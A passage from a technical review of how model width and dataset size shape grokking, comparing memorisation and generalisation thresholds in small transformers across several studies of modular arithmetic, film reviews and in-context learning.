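| Curve | Width at which 2,600 examples suffice | Threshold at width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 77 | 1,000 |
| Power law | 90 | 2,250 |
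| 2,000 + 64,000 / width | 107 | 2,500 |
| 2,667 + 1,365,333 / width² | None | 2,750 |

The last two curves level off at a floor. In the third, the floor is 2,000 examples, and the crossover lies just past the widest network that Huang and colleagues tried. The fourth has a floor of 2,667, so no network of any width would fully generalise from 2,600. Two points can't distinguish between these answers, which run from width 77 to never. (The straight line is the one that nobody should believe for long, because it reaches a threshold of zero examples at width 160.)

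The two points are also imprecise. The dataset sizes came in steps of 200, so the true thresholds could be up to 200 examples lower than the figures used here. If we allow for this in both points, the first two forecasts range from width 69 to 97. That is still slightly below 100, but reading "near-perfect" accuracy from a plotted curve adds more error.

The miss may have a cause other than the curve. The reported accuracies are averages over 11 seeds, and a single seed that fails to generalise lowers the average to 91%. Some of the runs at width 100 may also have needed more training. Results from other laboratories at width 128 hint at this. Zhu, Fu and colleagues, in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a one-layer transformer of that width on the same task and reached about 100% accuracy with 2,000 examples, while Varma and colleagues' fresh networks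 averaged roughly 70% with about the same number. Those results are closest to the power law and are hard to reconcile with a floor of 2,667, unless the floor depends on details of the set-up.

The forecast doesn't fail if its target is instead the width at which the two circuits contribute equally. Suppose this happens halfway through the transition, 500 examples below each of Huang and colleagues' thresholds. The points become 3,500 examples at width 32 and 2,500 at width 64, and both the straight line and the power law put the crossover for 2,600 examples at about width 60. This is compatible with their results, which showed no generalisation up to width 40 and partial generalisation in wider networks. But width 60 lies inside the range they measured, so this is interpolation, and almost any width from the mid-40s upwards would also have been compatible with the results.

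So the failed prediction is evidence against two curves under one definition of the crossover. It doesn't show that the threshold stops falling, or that the inversion is a bad method. A proper test would need thresholds at four or five widths, each with an error range, and a forecast recorded before anyone trained the larger networks.

### Mixing in data that has no rule

The inversion also assumes that the training set contains only one task. Huang and colleagues tested mixed training sets, combining 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples. The subtraction answers were random, so the network could only memorise them. The plus and minus signs distinguished the two sets of inputs. Network sizes ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024.

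On addition alone, a network of width 64 generalised from 3,000 examples. With the random subtractions added, accuracy on unseen additions stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger.

The exact factor deserves little weight because it seems to compare the smallest and largest networks in the experiment. A count based on standard layer shapes gives them about 64,000 and 101 million parameters, and the ratio between those counts is also about 1,570. If the factor does compare those two networks, the crossover could lie anywhere between the largest network and the next one down. Depth changed along with width, so this result isn't a point on the earlier curve. Huang and colleagues also reported the best of three runs here, whereas the addition results were averages. Using the best run should make generalisation appear at a smaller size, so it can't explain the delay.

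Their explanation is that a network that has to store random answers can't give up its memorising machinery, and learns the rule for addition only once it has plenty of spare parameters. To support this, they split each feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each position separately) into one section for addition and one for the random answers. The network then generalised on addition at a smaller size. However, doubling the random data from 3,000 to 6,000 examples made almost no difference to the size required. If spare parameters were the only factor, a network storing more answers should need to be larger, although widely spaced model sizes could hide such a shift.

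Even if the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude, it is a problem for simple forecasts. Both experiments used the same number of addition examples, yet a threshold curve measured on addition alone would have been wrong about the mixture by perhaps three orders of magnitude. The curve has to be measured on small models trained on the same mixture as the large one.

### Film reviews, and the opposite slope

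Zhu and colleagues found that larger models need more data. They trained networks to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using about 21,000 reviews for training and 7,000 for testing. Networks trained in the ordinary way don't grok on such data, so the researchers induced grokking by multiplying all the initial weights by ten and using weak weight decay. A one-layer transformer of width 128 memorised the training reviews early, but its test accuracy stayed at chance for about 350,000 steps before jumping to about 87%.

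The comparison across sizes used widths from 16 to 256 in steps of 16 and trained on 10% to 100% of the reviews. Wider networks needed a larger share of the reviews to reach 80% accuracy, and their accuracy averaged over all the dataset sizes was lower. The trend was the same as depth increased from two to six layers.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Positive or negative film review |
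| Widths | 32 to 64 | 16 to 256 |
| Initial weights | No enlargement reported | Ten times the standard size |
| Threshold | Near-perfect accuracy on unseen sums | About 80% accuracy on unseen reviews |
| As width grows | The threshold falls | The threshold rises |

Zhu and colleagues don't present their trend as a law for language models in general. They point out that it runs against the usual finding that larger models do better with the same data, and compare it to inverse scaling, the name for tasks on which larger models do worse. They suspect that their simplified set-up is responsible, and that ordinary large-scale training would restore the normal direction. (Their main result, that a critical dataset size exists for reviews as well as for sums, doesn't depend on the slope.)

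Double descent probably doesn't reconcile the two papers. Accuracy also falls with width from progression to ungrokking, so the film-review experiment could have stopped before accuracy recovered. But this would require the smallest networks to have too little capacity to memorize the training answers, which is implausible. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, even a network of width 16 has nearly half a million parameters in its word table alone, and it has to store only about 21,000 yes-or-no answers.

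### What could reverse the slope

The enlarged initial weights are a strong candidate. Zhu and colleagues estimate the time to generalise as

t ≈ ln(initial norm / norm at generalisation) / rate of decay

With the settings Zhu and colleagues used, weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 at each step. Decay alone would take about 230,000 steps to undo a tenfold enlargement of the weights, a large part of the 350,000 they observed. A wider network usually starts with a larger total norm. If the norm at which it generalises doesn't grow in proportion, the norm has further to fall, so the network takes longer to generalise and, at the end of a fixed training budget, will seem to have needed more data. Zhu and colleagues checked that a larger enlargement slows training and that stronger weight decay speeds it up, but not whether either one changes the slope of the threshold across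 model sizes.

Song and Ye varied the initial weights together with model size, at half, one and two times the standard scale. They studied a different crossover, the point at which networks begin to memorise before they generalise. They got usable results in only 5 of 15 cases and call the test inconclusive.

A more basic difference between the tasks is that modular addition has an exact rule, which gives a network that finds it perfect accuracy, while film reviews offer only many cues that are each right some of the time. On reviews, final accuracy rose gradually from about 67% with little data to about 80% with more, and nobody has identified separate memorising and generalising circuits in these networks. A wide network might pick up more of the misleading cues, in which case the upward slope would be real but would have little to do with competition between two circuits. Zhu and colleagues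 did train on modular addition, but at only one width, so their results can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the enlarged weights.

When accuracy rises gradually with dataset size, the choice of accuracy threshold matters as well. Zhu and colleagues write that the highest accuracies occurred where both the dataset and the model were large. If small models do better with few reviews and large models do better with many, their accuracy curves cross, and with a threshold above the crossing, the critical dataset size could fall with model size instead of rising. They report only the contour near 80%. With addition, the curves rise to near-perfect accuracy at every width, so the choice of threshold is less likely to reverse the trend, though it does change the critical dataset size.

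The remaining factor, the training budget, could explain both results. Wide networks may have looked good in Huang and colleagues' experiment because they learn faster, and bad in the film-review experiment because they started further from the norm they needed. Neither paper tests whether longer training would flatten its curve. A simple precaution would be to follow Song and Ye, who record a run that hasn't finished within its budget as unresolved instead of as a failure.

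### Evidence from other experiments

A few other experiments bear on the sign. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained simple networks without attention on modular arithmetic at widths from 16 to 512. Those of width 128 or less never reached near-perfect accuracy, while at width 192 and above all three seeds exceeded 99%. This agrees with Huang and colleagues about the direction, but the paper puts the failures down to a lack of parameters, which is a matter of capacity and not of which circuit is cheaper. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies a related threshold in simulations. It leaves open whether the threshold keeps falling as networks get wider, because wider simulations cost too much, and when width grew in proportion to the size of the input, the threshold rose slightly. (In the in-context learning experiments of Wurgaft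 and colleagues, greater width favoured the memorising solution.)

Combining thresholds from different papers doesn't show how the threshold changes with width, because the set-up matters more than the width. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on modular addition. They located the transition by measuring how strongly a network's internal activity concentrates in its five leading directions, and found it at 39 to 42% of all pairs. For modulus 113 that would be about 5,000 examples or slightly more. Zhu and colleagues' one-layer network of the same width needed no more than 2,000. Huang and colleagues' threshold was 3,000 at width 64, so the threshold rises with width if compared with Bi, Zhang and colleagues' result and falls if compared with Zhu and colleagues'.

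The critical dataset size can change even when the model and the data stay the same. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) found that a one-layer transformer learning addition or subtraction modulo 107 did not generalise from 25% of the pairs or fewer. It did generalise from 25% and from 20% when they also trained it to match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* used 20% of the pairs modulo 97 as its standard training set for producing grokking, without a second network. The critical dataset size therefore depends on the whole training recipe, and only thresholds measured with the same recipe can be combined into a curve of critical dataset size against model size.

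Bi and colleagues keep the network fixed and enlarge the modulus. They avoid width as a measure of size because, they argue, changing it moves from one class of model to another. Fixing the network makes their analysis cleaner, but a forecaster interested in larger models cannot do the same. Their argument is still a reason to doubt that thresholds at different widths must lie on one smooth curve.

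The most informative next experiment would probably be ungrokking at several widths. Each network would start with the rule already learned from the full table, so slow discovery of the rule could not be mistaken for a preference for memorising, although the shift back to memorising would still need time to finish. If the threshold still fell with width, the slope that Huang and colleagues found would reflect the circuits themselves rather than the speed of learning. The easiest way to investigate the conflict with the film-review results is to repeat the addition runs at several widths, with initial weights ten times larger and weak weight decay. If the threshold then rose with width, that would suggest the set-up causes the conflict, whereas a threshold that still fell would suggest the task does.

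## Forecasting from how fast each circuit is learned

Near a crossing, it can take millions of epochs to find out which circuit is stronger at convergence. Song and Ye ask instead which circuit a network learns first, which is easier to answer. Their work is the most direct attempt so far to predict a crossover size from measurements. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* had already suggested that networks learn different patterns at different speeds. Song and Ye use this idea to define two learning times that can be measured separately, and look for the model size at which they are equal.

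That size marks where memorising starts to come first, not which circuit wins in the end.

### How much a network can store

A network can't memorise a dataset that it has no room for, so the simplest forecast compares the size of the dataset with the network's information capacity, the number of bits of random data it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity as follows:

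1. Generate random sequences of 64 tokens (the symbols a language model reads), drawing each token from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. There is no pattern to learn.
2. Train a network on a fixed number of these sequences.
3. Work out how many bits it would take to write the sequences down with the network's help. A token to which the network gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits.
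4. Subtract this from the original number of bits. The difference is what the network has stored.
5. Repeat with more sequences until the stored amount stops rising.

For example, if a network gives every correct token a probability of one half, each sequence still takes 64 bits to encode, so the network has stored the other 640.

The plateau rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best way to store the data.

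Song and Ye applied the same method to their small transformers, with one random label per example, and got 0.785 bits per parameter. The training recipe probably explains much of the difference. They used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals during training. The first version of their paper, *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, gave 2.16 bits per parameter for the same kind of network trained without dropout. Capacity therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the network, so a forecaster can't use a figure measured in another laboratory.

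### Why capacity alone gives the wrong size

Song and Ye mostly studied division modulo a prime p, with half of all pairs as training data. For p = 113, that is 6,328 examples. Their vocabulary has 115 symbols (113 numbers, a division sign and an equals sign), so a random label carries log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits, and all 6,328 labels carry about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,200 parameters to memorize them.

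The simple forecast is that networks below this size must learn the rule, while larger ones memorise first. Morris and colleagues report a related pattern in models trained on ordinary text. As they enlarged the dataset, the models memorised until their capacity was full and only then began to generalise.

In modular division, however, networks with more than enough capacity still generalise at once. At p = 113, consistent memorising first seems to begin at about 140,000 parameters, roughly two and a half times the size that capacity suggests. The simple forecast leaves out how long memorising takes. Song and Ye trained a few networks on 6,328 random examples, with two seeds at each size:

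| Width | Parameters | Share of capacity that the data would fill | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 1,544,000 | 4% | 17 (average) |
| 64 | 146,000 | 38% | 814 (average) |
| 56 | 114,000 | 49% | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 52 | 99,000 | 56% | More than 30,000 in both runs |

The network of width 52 has the capacity to store nearly twice the data, yet it couldn't memorise the examples in 30,000 epochs. If the data follow a rule, a network of this size can learn it long before it could memorise all the examples.

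### The two learning times

The memorisation time, T_mem, is the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. The random dataset has the same number of examples as the real one and the same nominal number of bits per label. The generalisation time, T_gen, is the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99% accuracy on unseen examples of the real task. Song and Ye measured both times for the ten primes between 97 and 139, at widths up to 256, and averaged them over ten seeds. The predicted crossover is the model size at which the two times are equal.

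They compared this prediction with what networks do on the real task. The generalisation delay is the number of epochs between reaching 99% accuracy on the training examples and 98% on the unseen ones, or zero if the network generalises first. They took the smallest delay among the ten seeds, so a positive value means that all ten runs fitted the training data first. The onset of grokking is the smallest size tested at which the smallest delay is positive.

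Some of these runs show grokking only in a loose sense. Song and Ye's onset marks a change in the order of two events, which may be only a few epochs apart. At p = 113, the smallest delay was two epochs at width 62 and three at width 64. The network of Power and colleagues, by contrast, took around a thousand times as long to generalise as to fit its training data.

The random labels are also an imperfect stand-in for real ones. In the random datasets every input symbol is random, including those where the division and equals signs would be, so the two kinds of data could differ in difficulty even when they contain the same number of bits. Song and Ye calculate training accuracy by adding up the network's predictions during each epoch, while dropout is active. Scoring the same networks after each epoch, with dropout off, makes memorising look two to fourteen times faster.

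### How well the crossing matched the onset

For the ten primes, the rank correlation between predicted and measured sizes was 0.988, which means the two orderings differed only by one swap between neighbours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because larger primes mean larger datasets, and any estimate that grows with the dataset would put the primes in nearly the same order. A better test is to add the crossing to a regression on a simpler predictor. In this sample, doing so clearly improved the fit, whether the simpler predictor was the prime or the size at which capacity equals the dataset.

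The predicted sizes themselves were too large. The median onset was about 32% below the crossing. If this error were the same everywhere, a forecaster could multiply every prediction by 0.68 and carry on. But it depends on the accuracy thresholds, and grows to 51% if Song and Ye require 99% accuracy throughout. It varies even more with the training recipe:

| Change from the main experiment | Cases where both sizes could be located | Median onset, relative to the predicted size |
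|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 32% below |
| Learning rate of 0.0003 instead of 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 23% below |
| Training on 40% of pairs instead of 50% | 5 of 5 | 40% below |
| Training on 30% of pairs | 5 of 5 | 55% below |
| Weight decay of 0.3 instead of 1 | 6 of 6 | 60% below |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 3 of 6 | 78% below |
| Addition instead of division | 5 of 5 | 59% below |
| Multiplication instead of division | 5 of 5 | 60% below |

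At a weight decay of 0.01, the corrected prediction would still be about three times too large. The correction therefore has to come from the same recipe and task as the forecast, so someone must already have located some onsets there.

Within most of these settings the crossing still ranked the primes almost perfectly, but it didn't always beat simpler predictors. In the comparison of addition with division, adding it to the capacity estimate didn't detectably improve the predictions. Across the weight decay settings, it didn't improve predictions based on the prime and the weight decay. These samples are small, so a useful improvement could have gone unnoticed.

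There is hardly any evidence about other changes. Song and Ye varied the depth from two to ten layers and could locate both sizes in only 2 of 25 cases. When they varied the scale of the initial weights, they could locate both in 5 of 15, which is too few to tell whether the method works at any one scale. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that the method held up in every such test they ran. The current version counts the cases that couldn't be scored, and its conclusions are much weaker.

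### The fitted laws at p = 113

To predict beyond the ten primes, Song and Ye fitted a formula to each learning time:

T_mem = B × e^(γf)

T_gen = A × pᵃ × P^(−b)

P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. The fitted values are γ = 15.47, b = 1.109 and a ≈ −0.45. The time to memorise falls steeply with size while capacity is tight, then levels off at B epochs once capacity is ample. The time to generalise, T_gen, falls more steadily, by a little over half each time P doubles.

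Only the ratio of A to B affects where the curves cross. We can recover it from another of Song and Ye's results: the two fitted curves just touch at a modulus of 167.9 and a size of 1.845 million parameters. At that point the two times are equal and γf equals b. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

ln(T_mem / T_gen) = γf − b + b × ln(P / 1,845,000) − a × ln(p / 167.9)

The left side is positive when the network learns to generalise first, and zero at a crossing. For p = 113:

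1. The data would fill a network of 55,200 parameters, so f = 55,200 / P and γf = 854,000 / P.
2. The last term is 0.45 × ln(113 / 167.9) = −0.178.
3. Together, ln(T_mem / T_gen) = 854,000 / P − 1.287 + 1.109 × ln(P / 1,845,000).

| Parameters | T_mem / T_gen | Learned first, according to the laws |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 56 | Generalising circuit |
| 138,000 | 7.6 | Generalising circuit |
| 241,000 | 1.0 | Crossing |
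| 770,000 | 0.32 | Memorising circuit |
| 2,000,000 | 0.46 | Memorising circuit |
| 5,060,000 | 1.0 | Crossing |
| 10,000,000 | 2.0 | Generalising circuit |

The forecast for p = 113 is therefore about 240,000 parameters. In the measurements, all ten runs already fitted the training data first at width 62 (138,000 parameters), so the onset is at or below that size. It is probably not much lower, since the power law that Song and Ye drew through all ten onsets gives about 141,000 at this prime. The forecast is about 75% too high, which is typical of the fitted laws. They overshoot by a median factor of about 1.9 across the ten primes. These laws forecast less accurately than the measured curves because the fit adds its own error.

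The second crossing, at about 5 million parameters, follows from the shapes of the formulas. T_mem can't fall below B, while T_gen keeps falling, so generalising must eventually become faster again. But the data would fill only about 1% of the capacity of a network that size, and Song and Ye fitted the memorisation law to cases between 22% and 275%. They don't consider the upper crossing established, and some wide networks count against it. At p = 149 the laws put it at about 3.5 million parameters, yet networks of width 1,000, with about 32 million, still fitted their training data first by an average of 36 epochs. (At least one of the five runs had no delay.)

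### What comes first at the onset

The overshoot at p = 113 makes it unclear what these networks have learned when they fit their training data. At 138,000 parameters, memorising random labels should take around 1,000 epochs, and the laws predict that generalising finishes more than seven times sooner. Yet every run reached 99% accuracy on the training examples before it reached 98% on the unseen ones. The networks can't have fitted the training data that early by storing the whole table as slowly as they store random labels.

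A likely explanation is that the network fits the real examples partly with an unfinished version of the rule and stores the remainder. Song and Ye's measurements of a larger network, of width 128, are consistent with this. They tracked the wave-like features that the finished division circuit uses, which correspond to the frequencies in the Fourier circuit for addition. By epoch 40, the features that would eventually dominate already had more than twice the share they would have had if the total were spread evenly. Training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55, and accuracy on unseen examples reached 99% at epoch 95. This is a single run, and the researchers picked out the dominant features in hindsight, but it suggests that the onset doesn't always mark the size at which a complete memorising circuit appears first. Measuring each circuit's contribution to the logits just above and below the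 onset would show whether this is right.

Using the smallest delay among ten seeds can't explain the overshoot, because waiting until all ten runs show a delay makes the measured onset later and so closer to the prediction. Requiring only 98% accuracy on unseen examples also makes the onset later, if it has any effect. Switching off dropout would lower the memorisation curve, and therefore the predicted size. But networks would also count as having fitted the real training data earlier, so the measured onset would probably fall too.

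### Larger primes

Song and Ye's limit on consistent grokking is the modulus p at which the fitted curves touch, about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). They tested this limit with ten seeds at each size. All ten runs still memorised first at three of the sizes tested for p = 173, and at one size each for p = 181 and p = 191. For p = 193, 197 and 199, all ten runs did not memorise first at any size tested.

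The central estimate was therefore too low, but the last prime with consistent grokking lies just inside the interval. A rival forecast, which fits a power law to the ten measured onsets, did worse. It predicts that grokking begins at about 810,000 parameters for p = 197, with an interval from about 560,000 to 1.1 million, but Song and Ye tested sizes from 110,000 to 10 million and found none at which every run memorised first.

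The disappearance depends partly on how Song and Ye count consistent grokking. At p = 197, eight of ten runs at width 316 had a delay, so memorising first was still the usual outcome there. If they had used only their first five seeds, that size would have counted as consistent grokking, and so would one at p = 199. The delays at p = 197 were also short, lasting one or two epochs at width 316 and no more than six at any other width. An epoch contains about 38 weight updates at p = 197, compared with 10 at p = 97, so a delay of 20 updates spans two epochs at p = 97 but may not register at p = 197. This coarser measurement could account for some of the apparent limit, and recording accuracy every few updates would show how much.

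For eleven of the larger primes, Song and Ye also measured both learning times directly, using five seeds and ten widths for each prime. These results are the best available test of whether the laws can predict a size:

| Prime | Crossing predicted by the fitted laws | Crossing of the measured curves | Smallest tested size at which all five runs memorised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 710,000 | 620,000 | 740,000 |
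| 151 | 760,000 | 870,000 | 790,000 |
| 157 | 930,000 | 760,000 | 560,000 |
| 163 | 1.2 million | 980,000 | 790,000 |
| 167 | 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 2.5 million |
| 173 | None | 1.7 million | 1.8 million |
| 179 | None | 7.4 million | 6.0 million |
| 181 | None | 2.5 million | 3.4 million |
| 191 | None | 10 million | 4.3 million |
| 193 | None | 7.6 million | Not located |
| 197 | None | 12 million | 3.3 million |

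For primes up to 167 that weren't used in the fit, the laws predict the measured crossing to within a factor of 1.24 and the onset to within a factor of about 1.7. The measured onsets are rough because the tested widths were far apart. On a finer grid at p = 149, all ten runs already memorised first at about 436,000 parameters, so the law's prediction of 710,000 is again well above the onset.

The laws predict no crossing from 173 onwards, but the measured curves cross at every prime. The crossing appears in practically all resamplings of the seeds at 173, 179 and 181, but in only 84% of them at 197. The laws therefore have the wrong shape in this region, even though they predicted roughly where consistent grokking would end. This is hardly surprising, since the curves touch where the data would fill 7% of capacity, far below the 22% at which the fitted range begins. A small error in either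 curve there can create or remove a crossing.

Changing the amount of training data also tests the laws. With a smaller share of the pairs there is less to memorise, so the laws imply that consistent grokking can return at p = 197. Song and Ye saw it return at about 760,000 parameters when they trained on 40% of the pairs, and at about 210,000 on 30%. This matches the predicted direction, but the formula gets the sizes wrong. If the generalisation law stays the same, the formula gives no crossing at 40% and one at about 1 million parameters at 30%. The mismatch probably comes from that assumption, because networks usually take longer to generalise from less data, and Song and Ye have no formula for that effect.

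### Do the laws have a theoretical basis?

Extrapolation would be safer if theory explained why the two formulas have these shapes. For memorising, Song and Ye offer a model of interference. Each stored example blocks a small part of every attempted update, and many examples block it repeatedly. If each one blocks a fraction c/P of the update's squared length, then after n examples the expected fraction left is

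(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If the time to finish is inversely proportional to what is left, that time grows exponentially with the amount of data per parameter, as in the fitted law. With a plausible choice of c, the model gives γ between 11.6 and 15.4, while the fits give 11.1 or 15.5, depending on the range of data used. Song and Ye made this comparison after seeing the data and haven't measured c in a real network.

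γ also changes with the training recipe. In separate fits, it fell from 17.6 to 7.2 when each update used the whole training set instead of 512 examples. Laboratories often change the batch size as models grow, so a law fitted at one batch size may not describe larger models.

There is no comparable explanation for how generalisation time depends on size. Song and Ye don't derive the exponent 1.109, and in simplified networks they found a much weaker dependence on width, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.27.

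### What Song and Ye predicted in advance

Song and Ye trained networks on both sides of each crossing before comparing it with the onset, so the match across the ten original primes is not a forecast. The two measurements also overlap, because T_gen and the delay both come from the same record of accuracy on unseen examples. Song and Ye call the result an empirical diagnostic, and they didn't hold back any primes to test it on.

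The results for larger primes are a better test, since the laws were fitted only to primes up to 139. But Song and Ye analysed these results retrospectively, after revising the fit. They came closest to an advance prediction at p = 199, where they chose 19 widths and ten seeds before running anything and left the laws unchanged. The laws imply no consistent grokking at 199, and none occurred. However, this result was unsurprising, because they had chosen the widths to follow the grid already used at 197, where there was no consistent grokking either.

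Forecasting crossover sizes requires extrapolating to larger models, but all of this work extrapolates only to larger primes. The fits include networks of up to 2 million parameters, and every crossing that the laws roughly match lies below that size. Nobody has yet fitted the two learning times on small networks alone and used the fits to predict a crossing among larger ones.

This kind of forecast may be possible only over a narrow range of model sizes. At p = 113, memorising took more than 10,000 epochs with 114,000 parameters and didn't finish within 30,000 epochs with 99,000 parameters. The predicted crossing is at 241,000 parameters, so memorisation time becomes measurable only within about a factor of two of the size it is meant to predict. Even within the range used for the fit, 966 of the 1,640 memorisation runs never reached the threshold, and Song and Ye left them out of the averages.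 This makes memorising look faster than it is in the smallest networks, which a forecaster would depend on most. Longer runs would extend the range only slowly, because the time required rises exponentially as spare capacity shrinks.

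## Forecasting from loss and complexity in in-context learning

Song and Ye time each circuit in separate training runs. Wurgaft and colleagues instead fit a formula for how close a network's outputs come to the answers of an ideal memoriser and an ideal generaliser. The formula takes only three numbers from the network, and one of them changes smoothly with width, so it might be useful for forecasting a crossover size, although they haven't used it for that.

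Their networks do in-context learning, which requires no change to the weights. A language model does this when someone gives it three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and it translates the fourth into French.

### Familiar urns and new ones

The simplest of Wurgaft and colleagues' three experiments uses imaginary urns, each containing balls of m types in its own proportions. They generate D urns at random before training. For each training sequence, they pick one urn and draw balls from it with replacement, and a small transformer has to predict each ball from the ones before it. Each urn is one task, so D is the task diversity, which they vary from 4 to 4,096.

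A network can do well at this in two ways. The memorising predictor knows the D training urns and uses the balls drawn so far to judge which urn they came from. The generalising predictor knows nothing about particular urns and estimates the proportions from the balls alone. Suppose n balls have appeared so far, n_k of them of type k, and let w_d(k) be the share of type k in urn d. The probability that the next ball is of type k is then

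memorising: sum over all urns d of p_d × w_d(k), with p_d proportional to w_d(1)^n₁ × w_d(2)^n₂ × … × w_d(m)^n_m

generalising: (n_k + 1) / (n + m)

Here p_d is the probability that the balls came from urn d. The added 1 keeps the generalising predictor from ruling out a type that hasn't appeared yet. (The paper prints only the sequence length below the line, but the probabilities would then add up to more than 1.)

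For a small example, take two colours and two training urns, one 90% red and the other 20% red.

| Balls so far | Source | Memorising predictor: next ball red | Generalising predictor: next ball red | True share of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red | The training urn with 90% red | 89% | 80% | 90% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | A new urn | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The memorising predictor gets close to the truth after three balls if the urn is familiar. If the urn is new, the predictor settles on a familiar one instead, and further balls only raise the probability it assigns to that wrong urn.

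The other two experiments have the same structure. In linear regression, each task is a noisy linear rule from inputs to outputs, and the generalising predictor fits a new rule to the examples in the sequence. In classification, the network receives labelled items and then has to label another copy of one of them. The generalising predictor copies the label of the most similar item in the sequence, while the memorising predictor ignores the sequence and outputs the label learned in training.

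### Task-diversity thresholds

To place a network h between the generalising predictor G and the memorising predictor M, Wurgaft and colleagues measure distances between their outputs and calculate

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (distance from h to G − distance from h to M) / distance from G to M]

A value of 0 means the network matches the generalising predictor, and 1 means it matches the memorising one. With the amount of training fixed, the value falls from near 1 to near 0 as task diversity rises. The task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which a network switches.

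*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) put the threshold for small transformers at about 2^11.5 (roughly 2,900) tasks. Learning curves looked similar whether training lasted 500,000 steps or 2 million, which suggested that the threshold was fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks still generalised after 100,000 steps and were getting closer to the generalising predictor. But they were approaching the memorising predictor faster, so the relative distance was rising. With enough training, these networks might have switched to memorising too.

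The threshold also depends on how complicated each task is. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), which analyses a simplified transformer, measures task diversity as the number of tasks divided by their dimension. Raw task counts are therefore not directly comparable between experiments whose tasks differ in dimension.

### The formula

On average, the memorising predictor almost always has the lower loss on training sequences, so it is puzzling that networks generalise at all. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it by treating training as a contest between evidence and simplicity:

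1. The network's output is a blend, p × (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalising prediction). The rest of the formula determines p.
2. ΔL(D) is the average loss of the generalising predictor on training sequences minus that of the memorising predictor. Each sequence contributes about this much evidence for memorising.
3. Networks use data less efficiently than an ideal learner, so N training steps count as only γ × N^(1−α) steps' worth of evidence.
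4. A more complex predictor starts at a disadvantage. Its complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers compress the predictor's code and any data it needs with four standard programs and take the smallest result. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the urns, so its K grows with task diversity.
5. The exponent β sets how heavily the network penalises complexity.

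Together these give the log odds in favour of memorising:

η(N, D) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The free parameters are α, β and γ.

Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As evidence accumulates, memorising takes over. The switch comes when η = 0, at

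N* = [complexity penalty / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented example with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, each doubling of task diversity halves memorising's loss advantage and raises its penalty by about 41%.

| Tasks | Loss advantage of memorising | Complexity penalty | Steps until memorising takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 14.1 | 80,000 |
| 256 | 0.025 | 20 | 640,000 |
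| 512 | 0.0125 | 28.3 | 5.1 million |

If the formula is right, the measured threshold would be about 138 tasks after 100,000 training steps and about 297 after a million, so a threshold is meaningful only when given with a training budget.

### How well it predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 grids, each covering many combinations of training length and task diversity for one set-up. They fitted the three parameters separately for each grid, using 80% of the combinations and holding back the other 20%. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on linear regression, while the rank correlation on urns was 0.97 and agreement on classification was 0.92. They describe the predictions as almost perfect for the held-back combinations too, but their averages don't separate those from the fitted ones.

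This is impressive for three parameters, and removing any one of them made the fit worse. But the held-back combinations come from the same grids as the fitted ones, so the test mostly shows that the formula can interpolate. The experiment with longer training is closer to a forecast. It ran for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million steps with 512. The time until memorising took over rose faster than task diversity, as the formula implies. But at the two highest diversities, the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

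That experiment also needed a learning rate that fell during training. At a constant rate, networks tended to stop partway between the two predictors, whereas the formula predicts that they reach the memorising one. Lowering the rate didn't reliably solve this. In linear regression, it worked when the rate rose for the first 500 steps but failed when it rose for the first 5,000.

The complexity estimate also needed a correction. In three classification set-ups, networks trained on few tasks memorised much more than the formula predicted. The researchers multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five in those cases, which mostly fixed the mismatch. A forecaster who hadn't yet trained the networks would have had no reason to choose five, or to make any correction.

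### What changes with width

The most important result for the crossover size comes from varying the width of the feed-forward layers. Wurgaft and colleagues tested widths of 32, 256 and 512, keeping the rest of the network at width 64. Wider networks memorised at higher task diversities. (In modular addition, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that greater width favoured the rule.) K doesn't depend on the network, so the fit can only account for the effect of width through its free parameters. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, which means that the complexity penalty is weaker in wider networks.

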